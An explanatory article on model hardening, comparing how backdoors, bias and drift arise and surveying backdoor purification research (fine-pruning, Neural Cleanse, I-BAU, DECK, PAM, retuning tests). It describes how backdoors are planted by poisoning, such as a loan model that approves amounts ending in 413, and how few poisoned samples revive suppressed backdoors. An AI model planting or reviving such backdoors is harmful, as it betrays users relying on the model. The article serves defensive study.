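# Backdoors, bias and drift: what model hardening can and cannot remove

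## What is model hardening, and how do backdoors, bias and drift differ as its targets?

Model hardening means changing a trained machine-learning model, or the way its developers train it, so that unwanted behaviour becomes harder to bring out. The term comes from computer security, where hardening a server means removing ways to break in before anyone tries them. The three main targets of model hardening are backdoors, bias and drift. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone planted. Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups or viewpoints that the task does not justify, and the model mostly picks it up from its data. Drift is a growing mismatch between a model and what its users ask of it. The same tools vary widely in how well they work against each target, largely because a backdoor or a bias is already in the model when the defender starts work, while most drift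 is not.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

The models discussed here are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers the network multiplies by are its weights. A typical image classifier has millions of weights and a large language model has billions, all set by training rather than by hand. Training usually begins with random weights. It runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones (the loss), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This process repeats over the whole dataset, usually several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the training stage as the one in which a model learns parameters that minimise its error on the training data.

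Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already been trained, using a smaller dataset. A developer might do this to turn a general language model into a customer-service assistant, for instance. It costs far less than training from scratch, and it works because most of what the model learned before stays in place. This also limits fine-tuning as a repair, since the flaws a model has learned can stay in place too.

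A learned rule such as "reject applicants without a fixed address" is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, rather than stored as a separate entry. A defender therefore cannot look up a fault and delete it, and has to work from the model's behaviour or from statistical traces in its internal activity.

### A broad sense and a narrow one

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, uses the term "Model Hardening" for techniques that make a model robust to adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that someone has altered so that the model gets them wrong. One example is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such inputs during training and teaches the model the correct answer for each. NIST counts this among the few defences against altered inputs that have held up, and notes that it takes a lot of computation and usually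 lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary data. In the broad sense, hardening is any change to the weights or training that serves the same purpose, including work on bias and drift as well as purification, the attempt to remove a backdoor from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

Backdoor researchers often use the term much more narrowly. In *DECK*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) distinguish hardening from backdoor removal, in which a defender tries to eliminate a detected backdoor by retraining the model or cutting out neurons. They define hardening as a special kind of adversarial training in which the defender generates triggers that fool the model, then retrains it on correctly labelled inputs containing those triggers, whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor.

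Researchers harden even clean models because these have weaknesses that work just like backdoors. Tao and colleagues took a normally trained image classifier and searched for a change of colour tone that would make it mistake fish for birds. The change they found made it label 96% of the fish pictures in the validation set as birds, although the pictures still looked much the same to people. They call this a natural backdoor and suspect that the model relied too heavily on the typical colours of the target class. The hardening method also worked on planted backdoors. Across 50 poisoned models and six types of attack, it cut the average attack success rate from 99.06% to 1.94%, while the best of seven removal methods cut it to 14.58%.

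It makes sense to compare a repaired model with a similar model that nobody poisoned, rather than with one on which no trigger works. Because of natural backdoors, a model that is clean in that second sense may well not exist.

### One loan model with three faults

Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example only for backdoors, but the same bank can easily run into bias and drift too.

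The firm wants to sell approvals, so it builds the model to approve any application whose requested amount ends in the digits 413. A customer who would be refused 20,000 dollars asks for 20,413 and is approved. The digits are the trigger, and the guaranteed approval is the planted behaviour. A trigger can also be a phrase, a topic or a pattern of pixels. As NIST points out, it should be rare in normal use, since otherwise the backdoor would disrupt the model's ordinary work and raise suspicion.

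The usual way to plant such a backdoor is poisoning, which means putting crafted examples into the training data. Here the firm would copy some rejected applications, change the amounts so that they end in 413, relabel them "approved" and mix them in with the rest. The poisoned examples can be a tiny share of the data. Ordinary training teaches the model to use whatever predicts the label, and in those examples the digits predict approval perfectly. *BadNets* (2017) used this method to train backdoored image classifiers, with a small patch on the picture as the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 review by Gao, Doan and colleagues, traces neural-network backdoors to 2013 but dates their spread from *BadNets* and two other works of 2017.

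Poisoning and backdoors differ, though. Some poisoning needs no trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) separates attacks that touch only the training data from backdoor attacks, in which the attacker must also alter the input later. A firm that controls the whole training process can also plant a backdoor without poisoning any data, for example by tampering with the random numbers that training starts from.

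Bias can enter the model even if the firm is honest. Suppose the firm trains it on the bank's past decisions, in which loan officers turned down people from certain districts more often than their repayment records warranted. The model learns that pattern, and the address field alone is enough for the model to reproduce it. This requires no attacker or trigger, and the disparity affects every applicant from those districts. Anyone who compares outcomes by district can see it, but an overall accuracy figure can hide it by averaging results for the people the model treats badly with everyone else's.

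Three kinds of drift can occur after the bank releases the model. If the economy changes, prices may rise and people may ask for larger loans than anyone did in the training data. This is data drift, a change in the inputs over time. If a large local employer closes, customers with the same income and history as before may default more often. This is concept drift, in which the inputs look familiar but the correct answer has changed. In both cases, the model itself is the same as when it was released. Behavioural drift is a change in the model's own behaviour. For example, the bank might fine-tune the model on car loans and find that the fine-tuning, rather than any change in the market, has made it stricter about home loans.

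| Fault | Cause | In the weights when hardening takes place? | How to measure it | What removal would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | An attacker who poisons the data or controls the training | Yes | Success rate of the trigger, beside accuracy on ordinary inputs | The trigger loses its effect, and the behaviour returns no faster than in a model that never had it |
| Bias | Mostly patterns in the data and choices in the design; sometimes an attacker | Yes, mixed with knowledge that the task needs | Gap in outcomes or errors between groups in comparable cases | The unjustified gap closes, also for groups and cases outside the test |
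| Data drift and concept drift | Events in the world after release | No; the weights are the same as at release | Comparison of new inputs with training inputs; accuracy on recent cases whose outcome is known | Nothing to remove; the model has to learn something new |
| Behavioural drift | Updates, fine-tuning or long use | Yes, if an update has already caused it; a shift during long use may leave the weights untouched | The same fixed set of tests before and after the change | A return to the earlier conduct, or to the earlier version |

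AI Sweden's undated guide *Understanding AI security* supports the second column of answers for backdoors and bias. It lists inherited bias, data poisoning and backdoor attacks as weaknesses that training introduces, and calls such weaknesses permanent properties of the model. They are permanent only as long as nobody changes the weights again, and the problem of hardening is how much such changes can correct.

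The table's categories also overlap in practice. An attacker can plant a bias: Goldblum and colleagues cite a poisoning attack intended to make a model less fair across a whole population. Retraining a model to keep up with drift can also give attackers an opening. NIST describes systems that detect cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these systems on new sensor data because the plant's normal readings drift, and an attacker who feeds false readings into that data can train the detector to miss a real attack. Microsoft's chatbot Tay kept learning from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and users poisoned it in less than a day.

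### What a measured success rate can establish

The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, or ASR. Gao and colleagues define it as the share of clean test samples that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class once the tester has added the trigger. For $n$ test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a trigger $t$, a model $f$ and the attacker's target answer $y_t$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i \oplus t) = y_t\big]$$

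where $x_i \oplus t$ is the input with the trigger added, and the bracket counts 1 if the model gives the target answer and 0 if it does not. For the bank, the natural test takes 200 applications that the model rejects, changes each amount so that it ends in 413, and counts the approvals. Using only rejected applications matters. Good customers would get their loans anyway, and counting them would credit the trigger with approvals that it did not cause.

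Alongside ASR, researchers report clean accuracy, the share of inputs without a trigger that the model gets right. Clean accuracy reveals almost nothing about whether a backdoor exists, because a competent attacker keeps it high. As Gao and colleagues stress, a tester who checks only accuracy cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Rare triggers make detection even harder. If one genuine application in a million ends in the trigger digits, a test set of 10,000 applications has only about a 1% chance of containing one.

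Clean accuracy does show how much a repair harms the model's normal performance. A low ASR counts as a success only if the model still does its job, since a model that rejects everybody has an ASR of zero but is useless. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) describes a similar problem with backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that people attach to a language model to specialise it. The defence it examines deletes selected directions from the adapter's weights. Deleting all of them removes the backdoor, along with everything else the adapter had learned.

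Even a perfect score has limits, and a little arithmetic shows where they lie. Suppose the trigger still works on a fraction $p$ of rejected applications. The chance that a test of $n$ independent cases shows no success at all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest $p$ that the test cannot exclude at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 200$ this comes to about 1.5%. So a bank that sees no success in 200 triggered trials still has to allow that roughly one triggered application in 67 gets through, which could be enough for a firm that sells approvals. The limit falls to about 0.3% after 1,000 trials without a success and to 0.1% after about 3,000. With only 12 trials it is 22%.

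Fu and Gao poisoned one of their repaired adapters again and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 25.0% on 12 prompts. On 50 prompts, averaged over three runs, the rate was 43.33%.

The formula applies only to the trigger that the tester used, on inputs like those in the test. If the firm planted a second trigger, such as a particular spelling of a street name, then 200 trials with the digits 413 provide no information about it, and running more of them would not help.

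### Suppressed, erased, ruled out

A repaired model can therefore meet any of three standards, each requiring different evidence. Much of the confusion about purification comes from treating the weakest standard as if it were the strongest.

A fault is *suppressed* when it no longer shows in the tests run on the model. For a backdoor, the evidence is a low ASR at an acceptable clean accuracy, subject to the sampling limits above. A bank is better off once its model no longer reacts to 413, provided the attacker cannot vary the trigger and nobody trains the model further.

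A fault is *erased* when what the model had learned is gone, so that the fault returns no faster than in a model that never had it. A low attack success rate (ASR) is not enough to show this, because a model can keep most of the machinery of a backdoor with only the last connection cut. A better check is the retuning test, which the literature calls the Retuning Attack. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran it on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They trained each purified model for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of them poisoned, and measured ASR again. All the ordinary purification methods had brought ASR very low, but it rose quickly after retuning. For two of the strongest methods, one that prunes neurons and one that fine-tunes, it recovered to about 82% and 85% on average.

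Two controls make this convincing. Models that had never contained the backdoor still had a low ASR after the same five epochs, so the few poisoned images were not enough to teach the behaviour from nothing. ASR also stayed low in models that Min and colleagues had purified using the attacker's real trigger and correct labels. Erasure in this sense is therefore possible, at least for a defender who knows the trigger, though in practice defenders usually don't.

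A comparison between a purified model and a clean one has to include results from early in retraining. Fu and Gao retrained purified language-model adapters on five poisoned examples, and the attack success rate rose from 0% to 100% in one epoch. When they started from the clean base model, the same five examples produced a rate of 0% after the first epoch and 100% after the second. A tester who looked only after two epochs would have seen no difference between a model with a dormant backdoor and one that had never had it. The definition of erasure is therefore based on how fast the fault returns rather than whether it can return, since enough poisoned data will backdoor any model.

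Not every re-poisoning experiment includes a never-poisoned model for comparison. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained defended models on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples. Models defended by pruning regained a high attack success rate (ASR) with as few as 50 samples, while the paper's proposed method resisted re-poisoning much better. The other models in the comparison were an undefended one and two pruned ones, so the result ranks the defences but does not show whether the best of them behaves like a model that was never poisoned.

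A slow return is weaker evidence than a fast one. Fu and Gao also tried to poison an adapter whose earlier training was harmless, and it reached only 41.7% after the second epoch, well below the clean base model, because that training happened to work against the poisoned examples. A purified model might therefore resist the retuning test for reasons unrelated to whether the old backdoor is gone.

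Neuron activity inside the model provides a second kind of evidence. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) compared how backdoor-related neurons respond to triggered inputs before and after a defence, on a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the original backdoored model scores 1. Defended models kept high scores even where ASR had fallen nearly to zero. This is consistent with the retuning results, but computing the score requires the backdoored model, a clean counterpart and the trigger.

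Both kinds of evidence require knowing what the poisoned examples look like, because nobody can retrain a model on them otherwise. Tests of erasure therefore concern a known backdoor, while the bank's main worry may be a backdoor it doesn't know about.

A fault is *ruled out* only when a proof, or a training history that the user has good reason to trust, shows that it is absent. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. A clean test report can therefore never rule out a backdoor by itself. For certain simple training methods, they also prove that the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone with a complete view of the weights and training data. These stronger proofs do not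 cover the large networks now in use, so they do not show that every real backdoor is undetectable.

The alternative is to check how the model was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss methods by which a trainer could prove to the bank that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used at the start, since one of their backdoors is hidden only there. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training the model. This approach suits a bank that rents computing power much better than one that hires a firm for its expertise, because the second bank has no agreed algorithm to check against. The bank would also have to trust the data, because running the agreed algorithm correctly on poisoned data still produces a poisoned model.

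These standards fit backdoors best. With bias, a fully trusted training history may only confirm that the model learned the disparity from the bank's own records, and there is often no unbiased version of the model to serve as the control in a retuning test. Erasure does not apply to data drift or concept drift, because the weights contain nothing to erase, and a record of past training cannot rule out a future change in the economy.

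## How are backdoors removed from image classifiers, and are they gone afterwards?

Most research on removing backdoors uses image classifiers, which are small enough that researchers can poison, repair and retest dozens of them. The better current methods reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to a few percent for most known attacks, usually lowering accuracy by one to four points. But most of these repairs only suppress the backdoor, and a handful of poisoned images can restore it.

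The defender in these experiments has the model's weights and a small set of clean images, but doesn't know the trigger. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes, the clean set is usually 2,500 images, or 5% of the training data. That is too few to train a good replacement, so the defender has to repair the existing model.

Two recent papers each compare old and new defences against the same set of attacks. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tests nine defences against six attacks, and *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests nine against eight. Each paper also proposes its own method, so its figures for rival methods call for some caution.

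### Cutting out the neurons that respond to the trigger

Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2018, assumes that neurons that react to a backdoor's trigger are mostly inactive on ordinary images, because triggers are rare. The defender runs clean images through the network, records how active each neuron is, deletes the least active ones and fine-tunes the rest to recover some of the lost accuracy.

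Fine-pruning often fails to remove a backdoor. In the 2022 DECK experiments, which used triggers spread over the whole image, Tao and colleagues found that it left an attack success rate (ASR) of around 50% and lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. Iwahana and colleagues measured a lower average ASR of 19.57% across six attacks on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning reduced the ASR of four of these attacks to roughly 2% or less, but left it at 100% for BadNets, the oldest of the six, which uses a small patch as its trigger.

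Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), from 2021, targets sensitive neurons rather than inactive ones. It makes small changes to the network, chosen to do the most damage, and prunes the neurons that react most strongly, on the theory that these carry the backdoor.

Results for ANP vary so much between laboratories that no single figure is reliable. Against Blended, an attack that lays a faint pattern over the entire picture, ANP left an ASR of 0.30% in tests by Min and colleagues, 4.30% in those by Zhu and colleagues (2026) and 91.12% in those by Iwahana and colleagues. All three groups used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Part of the gap may come from tuning. Min and colleagues tried a range of pruning thresholds and reported the one that best combined low ASR with high accuracy. A real defender can't choose a threshold this way, because measuring ASR requires the trigger.

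Iwahana and colleagues give a plausible reason why pruning misses its target. Someone who has the trigger $\delta$ can measure how much it changes the activity $f_i$ of each neuron, averaged over clean images:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i(x+\delta) - f_i(x)\big]$$

Deleting the neurons with the largest trigger-activated change (TAC) removes the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. A defender who doesn't have the trigger must use a substitute for TAC, such as a neuron's quietness or sensitivity, and these substitutes often match TAC poorly.

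Pruning the wrong neurons can ruin a model. One method in the same comparison prunes channels by the size of their weights and needs no images. On a model backdoored with WaNet, an attack that warps images slightly, it left accuracy at 10.23% and the attack success rate at 100%. Since there were ten classes, the pruned model was probably giving nearly every image the attacker's label.

### Reconstructing the trigger and unlearning it

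Neural Cleanse, from 2019, tries to recover the trigger itself. It assumes that the attacker stamps a fixed pattern on part of the picture, so that a clean input $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern and $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it. The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For each class $y_t$ that the attacker might have chosen, the defender looks for the smallest mask that forces that label:

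$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i'),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term falls as more stamped pictures get the label $y_t$. The second grows with the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The defender then compares the classes to find the backdoor. Getting the model to label every kind of picture "frog" should require large changes to the pictures, unless the model has a shortcut to that class. Similarly, getting the bank's loan model to accept most rejected applicants would normally require changing their incomes and ages, but with the backdoor it requires changing only three digits. If one class needs an unusually small mask, the defender stamps the recovered trigger on clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them. This step, called unlearning, trains the model to ignore the trigger.

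The search has to run once for every class, so it is slow. In the DECK experiments, applying Neural Cleanse took 63 minutes on average, longer than the 46 minutes it took to train the original models.

Neural Cleanse still does well against the attacks of its own time. Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that it cut the attack success rate to 1.40% for BadNets and to zero for Blended. It failed completely against SIG, which adds faint stripes to the picture. SIG's success rate was 99.44% before the repair and 99.57% after it. Narcissus, a newer attack, still succeeded 80.88% of the time after the repair. Across the eight attacks, the success rate after repair averaged 28.06%, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

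SIG and Narcissus are clean-label attacks. The attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so the model learns the trigger together with the real features of that class. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to this entanglement. Trigger size can't fully explain them, since Blended's trigger also covers the full picture and Neural Cleanse removed that backdoor.

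The method that Iwahana and colleagues propose keeps the logic of Neural Cleanse but moves the search from the pixels to the network's last internal layer. For each class $k$ it finds the smallest shift $s_k$ that would push every clean image into that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^{\top}(s_k+\hat{x}_i)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for all } j\neq k \text{ and all } i$$

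Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the network's internal description of image $i$, and $w_k$ holds the weights that produce the score for class $k$. The constraint requires class $k$ to score at least as high as every other class on every shifted image. The problem is convex, so if a solution exists, there is exactly one best solution and a standard solver can find it, whereas a search over pixels may return a poor one. The defender then fine-tunes the model until it classifies images correctly even after the suspicious shift.

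On CIFAR-10, the new method cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.71% to 2.43% and lowered accuracy from 93.73% to 92.24%. It did worst against BadNets, where the ASR was still 10.88%. Two existing fine-tuning methods, FT-SAM and SAU, reached slightly lower averages of 2.02% and 1.14%. On a dataset of road signs, however, FT-SAM left an ASR of 34.09%. SAU remained effective there, but it lost more accuracy than the new method on both datasets.

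Iwahana and colleagues set the cut-off for an unusually small shift at 2 standard deviations below the mean of all classes for CIFAR-10 and at 3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. One class in a clean Tiny-ImageNet model was 2.45 standard deviations below the mean, so the CIFAR-10 cut-off would have flagged it. A defender with one suspicious model and no clean counterpart has to guess the right cut-off.

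### Fine-tuning against the worst case

Plain fine-tuning on clean images does little against many backdoors, because those images don't teach the model to ignore the trigger. In the DECK experiments, it lowered the average attack success rate across five types of attack only from 97.16% to 67.13%. Better methods add some pressure to unlearn the trigger, which clean images alone do not provide.

Feature shift tuning (FST), introduced in 2023, pushes the model's internal features away from those the backdoored version relied on. Four of the five researchers behind the 2024 retuning study also developed FST. That study reports that FST cut the success rates of all four attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 model to below 1%. Iwahana and colleagues measured an average success rate of 39.93% after FST, with the BadNets attack still at 100%.

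I-BAU, from 2022, treats removal as a contest between two optimisers. The inner one looks for a single perturbation $\delta$, within a permitted set $S$, that makes the model fail on as many clean images as possible. The outer one changes the weights $\theta$ so that the model classifies both the clean and the perturbed images correctly:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big\{\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),y)\big]+\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta;\theta),y)\big]\Big\}$$

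If the model has a backdoor, a perturbation close to its trigger should be among the most damaging, so the defender doesn't have to search each class separately. But every change to the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. I-BAU estimates this indirect effect, called an implicit hypergradient, and includes it in each update.

But the worst perturbation may not resemble the planted trigger. In the 2026 tests, I-BAU reduced BadNets to 1.50% but left Blended at 46.40%, SIG at 93.62% and Narcissus at 99.68%. Its average of 33.77% was higher than the older Neural Cleanse's, and it lowered accuracy by about three points.

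Zhu and colleagues try to correct this with an idea from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. Such models suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which a new task overwrites an old one, especially when the tasks are similar. Zhu and colleagues use this forgetting to remove the backdoor. They treat the clean task, the backdoor and the repair as three tasks in sequence and derive a condition for complete removal: the repair has to be closely aligned with the backdoor and independent of the clean task.

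BI-BAU searches for perturbations that exploit the weakness of the original backdoored model while keeping the main content of the picture, and it penalises weight changes that would harm performance on clean images. The version that needs no knowledge of the target class had the lowest average attack success rate in the comparison, 1.41% over the eight attacks, but it lost 4.31 points of accuracy.

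Accuracy fell much further than that average in the hardest cases. BI-BAU cut the SIG model's ASR to 0.51%, but accuracy fell from 88.81% to 78.29%, and the Narcissus model lost almost nine points of accuracy. When the trigger shares features with the class itself, a repair can't remove the backdoor without also removing some of what the model legitimately learned.

### Hardening on generated triggers

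MOTH and DECK are hardening methods in the narrow sense. Both rely on class distance, the amount of change needed to make a classifier mislabel most images of one class as another. A backdoor exists where that distance is exceptionally short.

MOTH takes two classes, say cats and dogs, and uses the search from Neural Cleanse to generate one trigger that turns cats into dogs and another that turns dogs into cats. It stamps the first on cat pictures and the second on dog pictures, trains the model to give the correct labels anyway, and then moves on to the pair of classes whose distance is likely to grow most. It measures distance roughly by the number of changed pixels, which suits patches but not triggers that recolour or warp the whole picture.

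DECK was designed for the latter kind. A fixed encoder turns the picture into abstract features, an adjustable layer alters them, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. DECK first trains the adjustable layer until the decoded pictures fool the model while still resembling the originals. It then trains the model to classify those pictures correctly, and repeats both steps with the improved model.

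The hardest test in the DECK experiments was an attack that gives pictures the colours of a sunrise and uses extra training to hide the backdoor from scanners. Of eight models attacked this way, seven still had an attack success rate (ASR) above 50% after MOTH. After DECK, the ASR across all eight was between 2.00% and 14.22%. DECK also reduced the ASR to 3.97% on a CIFAR-10 model with the SIG backdoor, which later defeated Neural Cleanse and I-BAU.

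The overall DECK average of 1.94% looks better than these figures because 34 of the 50 poisoned models had backdoors that react to photo filters, and DECK reduced the attack success rate on those to 0.55% on average. The other 16 averaged 4.90% and lost 1.83 points of accuracy. Tao and colleagues also tested DECK against an attacker who knows about it and poisons the model accordingly. With 20% of the data poisoned, this attack succeeded only 60.43% of the time, and DECK cut that to 9.94%.

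These results are from 2022, and neither of the recent comparisons includes MOTH or DECK. Tao and colleagues exclude patch triggers from DECK's scope, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger type would need both methods.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Short class distances also occur in normally trained models. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 such models and searched each for the kinds of triggers that attackers plant. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Other researchers' scanners, built to detect planted backdoors, found at most 65.

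Some of these natural triggers work better than planted ones. In one widely used image model, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. A planted patch in a comparable model took up 4.6% of the picture. The effect also occurs in text, where adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed one language classifier's output on 90% of the test reviews.

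Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and less to the network's design and training procedure. They require a backdoor to use a fixed transformation that works on most inputs and does not change what a person recognizes in the picture. This separates it from an ordinary adversarial example, which an attacker computes for one picture at a time. The count of 315 natural backdoors depends on this definition, especially on how much a picture may change before a person would recognize it as something else.

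Natural backdoors, which are weaknesses a model learns without an attacker planting them, complicate every method that searches for triggers. The smallest mask that forces a label may belong to a natural backdoor, and unlearning it can leave the planted trigger intact. Scanners also raise false alarms. In a US government competition to tell poisoned models from clean ones, the top entry wrongly flagged 14 clean models as poisoned in one round. After the DECK team hardened those 14, the same scanner flagged none of them.

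They also make it hard to define when a repaired model is "clean", so researchers compare it with a never-poisoned model on the attacker's specific trigger. This gives a usable baseline. In Min and colleagues' experiments, the planted triggers fooled never-poisoned CIFAR-10 models less than 1% of the time.

### How fast the backdoor comes back

The retuning test starts from this baseline and trains the model for five epochs on 1,000 images. Min and colleagues added the trigger and the attacker's label to only a few of those images: five for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for an attack whose invisible trigger differs from image to image, and two for a clean-label attack. The rest were ordinary images, which kept the model's general accuracy up.

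The test must use only a few poisoned images because clean models can learn backdoors too. Min and colleagues note that using ten BadNets images instead of five would significantly raise a clean model's attack success rate (ASR). The test is informative only within a narrow range, where there are enough images to revive an old backdoor but too few to create a new one.

Within that range, purified models had a much higher ASR after retuning than the never-poisoned control. In the tests using a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoned data, the control averaged 2.7% after retuning, while ASR rose from 2.9% to 98.3% in models purified by I-BAU and from 0.7% to 93.9% in those purified by FST. Over all the datasets and networks in the study, ASR recovered to about 82% for ANP and about 85% for FST. FST had the lowest ASR of all the ordinary methods before retuning, so a very low ASR after purification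 did not mean it would stay low.

In exact purification, the defender has the attacker's real trigger. Min and colleagues added it to 10% of the clean tuning images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned for 20 epochs. The attack success rate averaged 1.3% before retuning and 2.2% after it, much like the never-poisoned control. The procedure is otherwise ordinary fine-tuning, so accurate information about the trigger seems to be decisive. With BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger and trains on the reconstruction, the attack success rate rose back to 92.1% after retuning.

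### Stopping too close to the backdoored model

Min and colleagues explain the difference by where purification leaves the weights. Let $W_0$ be the weights of the backdoored model and $W_1$ those of the purified one. Every mixture

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

is itself a working set of weights, and a tester can measure the ASR at each point on the line between the two.

With the ordinary methods, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, the ASR was still 2% or less at that point, and the backdoor reappeared only when the backdoored model made up over 80%. The backdoor stayed inactive along the entire line between the ordinarily purified models and the exactly purified ones. Ordinary purification thus seems to move the model in the right direction but stop too early, so that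 a few poisoned images are enough to restore the backdoor.

"Distance" here means how much of this line stays free of the backdoor, not the size of the weight change. The pattern is only a correlation, and the better evidence comes from deliberately moving a model further away.

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) does this. It uses a reconstructed trigger, because the real one isn't available, and minimises the usual loss at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model than the current weights $W$:

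$$\min_{W}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert_2};\,x\right),\,y\right)\right]$$

At each step, PAM moves a distance $\rho$ from the current weights $W$ towards the backdoored weights $W_0$, computes the weight change needed there to classify the images correctly, and applies that change to $W$. Once the trigger stops working at $W$, there is almost nothing left to correct at that point. But the trigger still works a little closer to $W_0$, so the changes computed there continue to move $W$ away from the backdoored model.

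PAM brought the ASR after retuning down to 4.55% in the CIFAR-10 setting above, close to the result for exact purification. As $\rho$ increased, the backdoor-free part of the line grew longer and resistance to retuning improved, which supports the distance account. Accuracy also fell, by about two points on CIFAR-10 and nearly five on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ASR after retuning was 7.48%.

Two years later, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the retuning test with ten attacks, including several that Min and colleagues had not tested PAM against. The table shows average ASRs in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

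| Model | Min and colleagues, 4 attacks: before retuning | After | Zhu and colleagues (2026), 10 attacks: before retuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7 | 2.7 | – | – |
| Purified with the true trigger | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 | 17.1 | 51.4 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 | – | – |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 | – | – |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 | 25.5 | 68.3 |
| SAU | – | – | 10.8 | 77.7 |
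| PAM | 2.2 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 45.2 |
| BI-BAU, target class unknown | – | – | 3.9 | 12.5 |

The replication confirms the main finding, since every older method again lost much of its protection, but its results are much less favorable to PAM. Some of the poor results come from attacks that share features with the target class, such as Narcissus, where PAM went from zero to 72.66%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to PAM's reliance on a reconstructed trigger, because PAM moves away from the wrong thing if the reconstruction is poor.

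That doesn't explain BadNets, where the backdoor returned to 58.10% after PAM in the new test but only 3.90% in the original one. In the original test, Min and colleagues used a different $\rho$ for different attacks, 0.9 for BadNets and 0.5 for Blended, whereas a real defender doesn't know which attack to tune for. They also suggest choosing $\rho$ so that accuracy stays above a set level, which doesn't require knowing the attack. For ANP, the two experiments disagree in the other direction, with BadNets returning to 3.60% after retuning in 2026 but 100% in 2024. Results for single attacks evidently depend a lot on the set-up, so the averages deserve more weight.

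The 10.0% for models purified with the true trigger comes almost entirely from two of the ten attacks. This matters because exact purification is the best evidence that backdoors can be erased at all. One of the two attacks, Refool, disguises its trigger as a reflection in glass, and it returned to 70.80%. Training with the real trigger may have failed to erase the backdoor, or reflections may be so easy to learn that a few examples would teach them to any model. A never-poisoned control for Refool would settle the question, but the attack-by-attack comparison doesn't include one.

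BI-BAU held Refool's attack success rate to 11.60%, lower than removal using the true trigger did. Adversarial training may simply make a model slower to learn any new trigger, so the lower rate doesn't show that BI-BAU removed the backdoor more completely. BI-BAU also did less well on a vision transformer, a different type of network. Attack success there averaged 19.30% after retuning and returned to 54.98% for BadNets, while accuracy fell from 95.17% to 87.11%.

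### The trace in the neurons

Retuning tests a model by changing it, so it can't directly show what was there before. The backdoor existence coefficient, the neuron-level score from a separate group (Zhu and colleagues, 2024), is calculated without changing the purified model. The calculation first identifies the neurons that the backdoor uses in each layer of the original backdoored model. It then compares how strongly the trigger affects those neurons and the corresponding neurons in the purified model. Finally, it rescales these similarities and averages them over all layers.

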